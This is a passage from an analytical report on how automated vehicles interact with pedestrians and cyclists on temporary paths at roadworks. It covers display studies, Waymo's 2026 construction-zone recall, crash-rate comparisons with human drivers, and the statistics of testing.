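The same experiment also measured danger more directly, as the time between a pedestrian leaving the near car's path and the car arriving. This averaged 2.6 seconds when neither car had a display and 1.7 to 2.0 seconds when one did. In the worst combination, it fell to 1.2 seconds, below the team's 1.5-second threshold for a serious conflict.

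Each additional unit of trust in displays was also associated with about 16 percent higher odds of a serious conflict in the near lane, and each additional unit of trust in automated vehicles with about 13 percent higher odds. Better knowledge of displays was associated with lower odds. These correlations don't prove that trust caused the risky crossings, but they support the concern about overtrust.

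Supporters of displays reasonably reply that the car should describe its own behaviour and leave the decision to the pedestrian. Tran and colleagues found broad agreement on this in earlier reviews. However, changing the wording reduces the problem without removing it. Ye and colleagues' participants rated instructions as more useful and satisfying than messages about the car, and spent a larger share of their time looking at the messages about the car. "Braking" also misled more people than "Walk" in two of the six combinations.

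### Several people, no standard and no sound

A display that faces several people can't easily show whom it is meant for. If one walker a minute arrives at random on the example street, two or more will be on the path about 20 percent of the time. If a car stops for the person at the nearest gap and signals that it is yielding, someone farther along could think the signal is meant for them. A message about the car's movement would be safer because it doesn't imply that the car will yield to a particular person. A projection onto the road could mark where the car will stop, but the barricades might hide it.

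People also have to learn what the signals mean, which is difficult when companies use different ones. According to Tran and colleagues, Baidu and Pony.ai signal mainly through how their cars move, while Zoox uses coloured lights and ordinary indicators. Waymo's roof display at first helped passengers find their car, but by 2023 it could also show symbols about pedestrians crossing and warn cyclists that a door was about to open.

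Regulations have not settled how automated vehicles should signal to pedestrians and cyclists. American lighting rules restrict the colours and flashing patterns that carmakers can use, and a United Nations regulation allows only white symbols to be projected onto the road. China has drafted a national standard for lamps that show when a car is driving itself, and Mercedes-Benz has received approval for turquoise ones, but these lamps don't show whether the car will yield. Supporters of displays could fairly argue that the lack of a standard is a reason to write one, not to abandon displays. However, a standard would help only if its signal worked among the flashing lights and temporary signs at roadworks, and light bands are the least self-explanatory option.

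Blind people can't use a visual display. Colley and colleagues cite earlier work in which people with impaired vision preferred clear speech. A spoken message would reach them, but it has the same problem as "Walk" when several people hear it. Tran and colleagues also report that sound works poorly in noisy places, and roadworks are often noisy. A sound from the vehicle could also mask traffic noise, as could an audible alert at the closure.

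### What cyclists can see

Researchers have studied cyclists much less than pedestrians. Tran and colleagues counted 424 publications about pedestrians and 51 about cyclists. A rider often has a car alongside or behind, has to keep looking ahead, and can't stand still to study a display.

In Colley and colleagues' experiment, the cyclist group wore virtual-reality headsets and rode a stationary bicycle straight through a junction while automated cars turned right across their path. The cyclists had right of way but felt less safe than the other groups, with an average rating of 0.87 compared with 1.23 for pedestrians and 1.28 for drivers.

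The display raised perceived safety for all three groups, but cyclists took longer to reach the junction with it (20.2 seconds) than without it (18.8 seconds), a statistically significant difference with an effect size of 0.11. Drivers became slightly faster. In two of the three traffic conditions, cyclists also looked at the automated cars more when the display was on, so they may have slowed down to interpret it. That would be a poor result on a street where riders also need to watch for cones and ramps, but the slowing might equally reflect useful caution.

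When pedestrians were crossing the cyclists' route, cyclists first looked at the car about 3.4 seconds sooner with the light display than without it. In the other conditions, the display made almost no difference.

In the merge on the example street, the car is travelling at 30 mph and the bicycle at 10 mph. Suppose the rider looks over their shoulder for one second, starting when the car is 60 metres behind. If the car holds its speed, it is 51.1 metres away at the end of that second. If it starts braking at 2 m/s² when the glance begins, it is 52.1 metres away. To tell whether the car is braking, the rider would have to notice a one-metre difference at about 50 metres, which seems unlikely in a quick glance.

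A front display could help here, since its light would show a change before the car's movement does. But the rider would have to recognise the light in the same second and know that it applied to them. Having the car slow before the rider looks back would be more dependable. A car that had already matched the bicycle's speed would stay the same size in the rider's view, which is much easier to recognise than gentle braking.

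Cyclists who see no sign that the car is slowing may stop at the end of the cycle lane. If the car has slowed to let them in, both could end up waiting. The car could resolve this by staying well back, and it should not creep forward while the cyclist decides.

### Will people step out more freely?

Millard-Ball (2018), in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, used game theory to argue that people will take advantage of cars that always give way. As Scientific American explains, his model treats a crossing as a game of chicken between a pedestrian and a driver. Each would prefer to go first, but a collision is the worst result for both, so either the pedestrian waits or the driver yields.

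A pedestrian can't be sure that a human driver will stop, because the driver may be drunk or distracted. In UC Santa Cruz's *Driving Change*, Millard-Ball explains that a pedestrian knows an automated vehicle will be neither, and that it will follow the law. This removes the threat that normally keeps the pedestrian waiting, so pedestrians could cross wherever they liked, and traffic would slow down.

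A simple calculation shows how much confidence this requires. Let b be the benefit of crossing now rather than waiting, c the harm of being hit, and q the chance that the car hits the person. Stepping out is worthwhile when (1 − q) × b is greater than q × c, which means that

q < b / (b + c)

If being hit is 10,000 times as bad as waiting, q has to be below about 1 in 10,000. These numbers are illustrative and not Millard-Ball's, but they show that people need to believe the car will almost never hit them. A car that is merely more careful than an average driver wouldn't be enough.

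Later evidence is mixed. The Changing Lanes essay *Robotaxis Have a Bullying Problem* claims that pedestrians in Phoenix are already exploiting cautious robotaxis, but it offers anecdotes rather than counts. Hulse's *Pedestrians' perceived vulnerability and observed behaviours relating to crossing and passing* connects Millard-Ball's argument to the older idea that safety measures can lose some of their benefit when people respond by taking more risks. The link between trust and serious conflicts in Ye and colleagues' experiment fits this idea, although the experiment used virtual reality, where participants could not be hit.

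The assumption that the cars always yield is also doubtful. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, December 2024) describes how the journalist Geoffrey Fowler recorded more than a dozen Waymo cars in one week that didn't stop for him at a marked crossing in San Francisco. He stepped onto the crossing and waited to see what each car would do. According to Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop For Pedestrians In Crosswalks?*, Waymo replied that its cars consider signs of a pedestrian's intent, including forward movement, and may not stop if adjacent cars don't yield.

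This doesn't completely refute Millard-Ball, because Fowler showed that the cars didn't always give way to someone who had paused, not that they would hit someone who kept walking. A pedestrian who believes the car will brake for anyone in its path might learn to step out more boldly. The cars may also start to yield less often. WDEF's *Driverless Taxis Display Human-Like Behaviors on San Francisco Streets* reports that a Waymo car crept forward before a pedestrian had finished crossing, and that the company wants its cars to be assertive. If that continues, pedestrians will have less reason to assume the car will wait.

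Even a car that always yields needs about 29 metres to stop from 30 mph with firm braking, so it could hit someone who stepped out 15 metres ahead, expecting it to yield. Slowing before the openings would protect overconfident pedestrians too.

In Planetizen's *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, Millard-Ball also suggests that cities could respond by fencing pedestrians in to keep traffic moving, or by building streets that favour people on foot. For *Planning for walking and cycling in an autonomous-vehicle future*, Botello, Buehler and colleagues (2019) interviewed 15 American experts, who commonly predicted that one drawback would be more regulation of how people walk and cycle. An encroaching path is already fenced, so if pedestrians become more willing to step out, they should do so mostly at its ends and openings. Cyclists are less constrained, and Changing Lanes predicts that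 they will stop checking before they merge in front of automated vehicles, which would be particularly dangerous where a cycle lane ends at a barricade.

### A narrow path with barricades and workers

The barricades that hide people from a car also hide parts of the car from them. The table applies the same geometry as before to a display on a car in the centre of the 11-foot lane, seen from the middle of the path. The assumed eye heights are 1.6 metres for a standing adult, 1.2 metres for a wheelchair user and 0.9 metres for a small child.

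| Person | Bumper display, 0.5 m high | Roof display, 1.8 m high |
|---|---|---|
| Standing adult | Visible over a 36-inch or 48-inch barricade | Visible over both |
| Wheelchair user | Visible over 36 inches only | Visible over both |
| Small child | Hidden by both | Visible over 36 inches only |

A roof display is better for this street. The same barricades also hide the car's wheels and lower body from a child, who would have less movement to judge it by. A child who can't see the car properly may rely on its sound, which could be hard to hear over machinery. Low or open barricades would therefore help the child see the car and the car detect the child.

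A kerb normally shows people where to wait and gives them somewhere to retreat to. On the example street, the path and the traffic lane are at the same level. Someone who steps through a gap and changes their mind has to get back through the same gap, perhaps with a pushchair or with people behind them. A clear waiting space at each gap, set back from the traffic lane, would give people time to watch the car before stepping out.

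At roadworks, signs and workers give instructions that are unusual at an ordinary crossing. A flashing arrow board is there to direct merging drivers, but it could distract a pedestrian from a pulsing light on a car. Colley and colleagues added bystanders and crossing traffic to their experiment and found the display still helped, but they didn't include flashing lights or roadworks signs.

A flagger, who directs traffic by hand, may have the strongest influence on whether people expect a vehicle to stop. People have good reason to follow a worker who waves them across, even if the car hasn't slowed. But automated vehicles aren't always able to interpret hand signals, so the car might not recognise that the worker has stopped the traffic. The flagger could avoid sending people in front of a moving car by waiting for it to stop before waving anyone across.

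## What does the road record show?

In April and May 2026, Waymo's robotaxis drove into freeway construction zones at least thirteen times, and the company recalled all its cars that could use freeways without a driver. These incidents are some of the best-documented failures of automated vehicles at roadworks. But members of the public don't walk or cycle on freeways, so the incidents are only indirect evidence of how automated vehicles behave around people on a temporary path on a city street.

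### The freeway recall

Waymo described the events in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. The recall covered 3,871 driving systems.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six events in Phoenix, cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway works |
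| From 20 April | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures and response to them |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active works |
| 19 May | Waymo restricted freeway driving again |
| 8 June | Waymo decided on a recall |
| 16 June | Waymo began to update the software |
| 25 June | The cars began to return to freeways |
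| 29 June | All vehicles capable of driverless operation had the new software |

In Phoenix, the cars didn't recognise the closure signs. In the Bay Area, Waymo said the software either failed to recognise the works or gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, but it didn't separate the two causes. The priority error is more worrying for an encroaching path, because a car could detect the barricades and still cross them. On the example street, a car that ranked an oncoming van as the greater danger might swerve into the path, and making the barricades easier to detect wouldn't prevent that.

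In ABC7 Los Angeles' *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026), a passenger said that a Waymo on Highway 101 that May first tried to merge into other lanes, then drove through the cones and sped up. A highway patrol car chased it while someone shouted at the Waymo to stop. Waymo's filing lists no collisions or injuries. In *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*, Popa (2026) puts the number of incidents at thirteen, although Waymo also mentions "other events" without describing them.

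The new software recognises freeway works better, gives them more weight relative to other hazards and responds better to emergency vehicles there. It also slows the car when it detects that it may be in a construction zone. This last change would suit an encroaching path, because the car can slow down before it has fully identified the layout. However, Waymo describes the remedy only in terms of freeways. The recall also excluded cars that can't use freeways without a driver, so it provides little evidence of how the recalled or the excluded cars handle a coned-off lane in a city.

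Waymo also changed its operations to better identify planned roadworks before a car reaches them. A public data feed could supply that information, but the filing doesn't identify Waymo's source.

### Incidents on city streets

Companies must report crashes to NHTSA under the Standing General Order. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar*, lists three serious crashes involving pedestrians. One is the Tempe crash. In 2023, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a woman 20 feet after a human driver had hit her, and in 2026 a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old in a school zone in Santa Monica. Fitzgerald doesn't connect any of them with roadworks. The collision that a city official in Austin described involved a lane closure, but the works had already ended and no pedestrian appears in the account.

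Near misses mostly become public when a company or a passenger releases a video. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) describes two videos from Waymo. In one, a robotaxi stopped in time for a pedestrian who ran out from behind a parked car. In the other, a robotaxi avoided a cyclist who crossed against a red light at night. The first is a fair test of how the car reacts to a hidden person, and is much like someone stepping out from behind a barricade. But Waymo chose the clips, so they can't be used to tell how often its cars avoid such collisions.

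Blocked routes cause harm that crash counts don't include. Fitzgerald's examples include robotaxis that parked in cycle lanes or obstructed emergency vehicles. Tsipursky (2026), in *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules*, reports that NHTSA warned in July of a pattern of driverless vehicles interfering with first responders. A robotaxi stopped in a cycle lane forces riders into traffic as a barricade does, but without a taper or warning sign. If one stopped across the ramp to a temporary path, a wheelchair user might be unable to get on or off the path. California's new reports on immobilised vehicles should include some of these cases, but may not record whether anyone was waiting to get past.

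### Robotaxis compared with human drivers

Waymo publishes the newest comparison between its cars and human drivers for crashes involving pedestrians and cyclists. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company uses police records from those areas to estimate how many crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

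Waymo's cars had 7 crashes that injured a pedestrian, where human drivers would have had 93. For cyclists, Waymo's cars had 9 and human drivers would have had 65. Waymo's counts are small, so chance could noticeably affect them. The ranges in the table are 95 percent intervals calculated from these counts, on the assumption that the human figures are exact.

| | Waymo's comparison | IIHS comparison |
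|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | About 50 million, 2021 to 2024 |
| Crashes counted | Any reported injury | Serious enough that a reasonable person would tell the police |
| All such crashes | 82% fewer (79 to 85%) | 68% fewer (60 to 76%) |
| With pedestrians | 93% fewer (84 to 97%) | No separate figure |
| With cyclists | 86% fewer (74 to 94%) | No separate figure |

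The second column comes from *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by researchers at the insurers' institute IIHS. They read the written account of each crash to judge whether someone would have reported it. Waymo had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, Smart Cities Dive reports. Many people don't report crashes they should, which would make the human rate, and therefore Waymo's advantage, look smaller than it is.

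The advantage varied by city. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 35 percent lower in San Francisco and, based on a small sample, 4 percent higher in Austin.

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study from Waymo's research programme, found statistically significant reductions in injury crashes with pedestrians and with cyclists over 56.7 million miles. Both crash rates have stayed below the human benchmarks as the mileage has grown almost fivefold.

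Waymo is assessing its own cars, but it uses crash reports that it must file with the government, and it publishes its data so that others can repeat the analysis. IIHS is independent, but it also had to rely on Waymo for the mileage. Other operators don't publish their mileage, so nobody can calculate comparable rates for them.

Waymo also raises the human injury figures to allow for the estimated 32 percent of injury crashes that are not reported to police. That estimate is national and may not fit every city. Without the adjustment, the reductions would be smaller but still large. The expected number of pedestrian crashes would fall from 93 to about 63, and the reduction would fall from 93 to 89 percent. For cyclists, the reduction would fall from 86 to 80 percent.

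Robotaxis often travel empty, which leaves fewer people in them to be injured (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Jang (2026) measured this effect in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, a study of 2,450 federal crash reports from several companies. A smaller share of automated vehicles' crashes than of human drivers' crashes caused an injury, and empty cars accounted for about 42 percent of the gap. Empty cars are a serious problem for comparisons of all injuries, but much less so for comparisons of injuries to pedestrians and cyclists, who can be injured whether or not the car has a passenger.

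The comparison also uses a human average that includes drunk and distracted drivers. Fitzgerald considers "safer than humans" too low a standard. Waymo would also like to compare its cars with unimpaired drivers, but says nobody has good data on how far those drivers travel.

A more important limitation for temporary paths is that Waymo's cars keep to roads the company has mapped in advance, as analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note. Most of the 271.3 million miles were presumably on streets that matched the map. The results are strong evidence that the cars usually avoid people in ordinary traffic, which they would also need to do beside an encroaching path, but much weaker evidence of how they behave when people are walking where the map shows a traffic lane.

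Finally, the comparison leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, because police data on human drivers generally exclude them too. This makes the comparison fairer, but it also omits crashes in which a cyclist swerves into a barricade to avoid the car.

### Separating work zones from other streets

None of these comparisons reports work zones separately. Waymo divides its crashes by city, severity and type, such as pedestrian, cyclist or single-vehicle. Jang's analysis also divides them by type, so a pedestrian crash at roadworks would be in the same category as one at an ordinary junction.

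A researcher could try to identify the relevant crashes by matching the day and location of each crash in Waymo's downloadable files with a city's closure records. They could also search the written accounts in the federal reports for words such as "cone" or "construction", but the operators write these accounts and may leave out important facts. In Jang's data, at least 18 percent of the accounts of crashes with an airbag deployment didn't mention the airbag, so accounts could easily omit barricades too.

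The overall totals can't settle the question either. Waymo's cars had 7 crashes, compared with 93 expected of human drivers. Shaw and Oneyear assumed that 15 percent of non-fatal pedestrian injuries happen at roadworks. If the same share applied to the 93 crashes, human drivers would have had about 14 at roadworks, and Waymo's cars would have done better even if all 7 of their crashes had happened there. But if the true share was 2 percent, human drivers would have had about 2 crashes at roadworks, and Waymo's cars could have had nearly four times as many. Both cases assume the worst about where Waymo's crashes happened, but the published totals don't rule it out.

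A crash rate for work zones also requires the number of miles driven through them. Waymo publishes its total mileage up to June 2026 for small areas of each city, but these totals don't show how often its cars passed a site during the days or weeks of roadworks.

The necessary mileage would be large. On average, human drivers would have had 93 / 271.3, or 0.34, pedestrian injury crashes per million miles. If Waymo's cars had none at roadworks, showing with 95 percent confidence that their rate there was lower than this would take

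−ln(0.05) / 0.34

or about 8.7 million miles through roadworks. If 1 percent of Waymo's driving has been through roadworks, it has covered only about 2.7 million. Even the full 8.7 million would compare robotaxis at roadworks with human drivers on all streets, and only some of those miles would be beside temporary paths.

### What remote assistance can do

In unusual situations, a Waymo car can contact a human agent for more information about its surroundings. Waymo's crash figures therefore reflect the combined performance of the cars and the people who help them. Waymo calls this help remote assistance and reports that an independent audit found the programme consistent with industry best practice.

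Elsewhere, a remote worker may do more. Cruise listed a remote operator in its federal reports even when nobody was in the driver's seat. Jang points out that such an operator might have been steering the car, which is arguably human driving. If only reports that list no operator of any kind count as driverless, there were 456 driverless incidents from 2021 to 2024, 455 of them Waymo's. Including reports that list a remote operator raises the total to 576.

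Remote assistance is too slow to help when someone steps out of a path. If an agent took ten seconds to answer, a car at 30 mph would travel 134 metres, more than twice the length of the path on the example street. The agent could help earlier, while the car is still approaching slowly or has stopped, for instance by confirming that the kerb lane has become a footpath. But if the agent sees only what the car's cameras see, the agent can't spot a child hidden from them.

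A car that stops to wait for an answer may also be hit. In Jang's data, automated vehicles were stationary in 65 percent of their sideswipe crashes with vehicles going the same way, compared with 6 percent for human-driven vehicles. Those crashes weren't specifically at roadworks, but drivers squeezing past a stationary car in a narrow lane seem likely to face a similar risk.

A remote agent could also mistake an empty path for an open lane and approve a route through it. Tsipursky argues that regulators should know what remote agents can authorise, how companies log those decisions and how quickly they can withdraw the authority. A company could, for example, prohibit agents from approving any route across a line of barricades unless a worker at the site had confirmed it. Tsipursky also wants manufacturers to demonstrate what their vehicles do at temporary layouts and when the software's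 confidence drops. NHTSA could require this in the first federal performance standards for automated vehicles, which it is developing.

### Tests with people on an encroaching path

None of the closest published tests included an automated vehicle with people on an encroaching path. Carnegie Mellon's trials used altered road layouts but no temporary footpath, and FHWA's included a hidden pedestrian but no roadworks. Companies may have run such tests privately, but unpublished results can't reassure outsiders. Sahu and colleagues still describe safe driving through work zones in general as an open problem.

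An outside organisation could run the missing test. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on the University of Michigan's Mcity track. The system demonstrated only 6 of 14 driving competencies and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. The tests also revealed dangerous situations the team hadn't known about. The results show that outside testing can find serious faults before a system reaches public roads, though the figures don't apply to commercial robotaxis.

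### How many trials are enough

Suppose that a tester repeatedly sends an automated vehicle past a temporary path while someone steps out, far enough ahead for the vehicle to stop. The trial is a success if the vehicle gives way safely. If its true success rate is p, the chance that it succeeds in n independent trials in a row is

p^n

At a success rate of 99 percent, the chance of 299 successes in a row is 0.99^299, or just under 5 percent. A vehicle with a lower success rate would be even less likely to manage it. So if a vehicle does pass all 299 trials, the tester can conclude with 95 percent confidence that its success rate is at least 99 percent. The general formula for the number of trials is

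n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(p)

A single failure increases the number considerably.

| Success rate to demonstrate | Trials with no failures | Trials with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

The tester has to set the number of trials in advance, because continuing to test after each failure until the figures look good enough would overstate the vehicle's reliability.

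Giving way 99 percent of the time isn't good enough for a busy path. If one walker a minute uses the example street's path for ten hours a day, 600 walkers use it daily. If one in a hundred steps out in front of a car, and all the cars are automated, there are six encounters a day. At 99 percent, a car would fail to give way about once every 17 days. At 99.9 percent, it would happen about once every 167 days, but a city with 100 such paths would still have a failure every day or two. Many of these failures wouldn't injure anyone, because the pedestrian might stop or jump back.

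### Why repeated runs don't count as independent

The formula works only if each trial provides new information. Repeated runs at one site share the same barricades, sightlines and road markings. If the software can detect a person over that barricade once, it will probably do so every time, so the 299th run adds almost nothing to the first. But a higher panel on the next street might hide the person completely.

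The table shows the extreme case, in which all runs at the same site have the same result.

| How the tester spreads 299 successful runs | Independent trials | Success rate supported at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 299 sites, one run each | 299 | 99% |
| 13 sites, 23 runs each | 13 | 79% |
| One site, 299 runs | 1 | 5% |

Real results would usually vary somewhat between runs. A common approximation for the number of independent trials is

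n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

where m is the number of runs at each site and r is the correlation between their results, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With 13 sites and a correlation of 0.5, the 299 runs are worth about 25 independent trials, which support a success rate of only 89 percent.

The recall shows that failures can cluster. Five of the six Phoenix events happened on one day, and all seven Bay Area events happened on one day. Cars with the same software can fail in the same way at similar closures, so testing more cars is no substitute for testing more sites. For a similar reason, Sahu and colleagues counted repeats of one layout as a single case when they reanalysed their simulation results.

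The sites also have to resemble those the vehicle will encounter. A random sample of 299 paths across several cities would be much more informative than 299 tidy layouts on a test track, because it would include crooked barricades, missing signs and old lane lines. The result would still be an average, so a vehicle that did well with adults in daylight could do badly with children at night. Showing a 99 percent success rate separately for adults, children, wheelchair users and cyclists, by day and by night, would take eight sets of 299 trials, or 2,392 trials.

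Testers can't safely ask real people to step in front of a car repeatedly. Dummies and simulations avoid the danger, but a dummy doesn't hesitate or look back, and a simulation may not reproduce how a barricade hides people from real sensors. Waymo's cars drive millions of miles a week, so ordinary driving could provide many more roadwork sites to study. But if everyone stays behind the barricades, a safe pass shows only that the car kept out of the path, not whether it would have yielded to someone stepping out.
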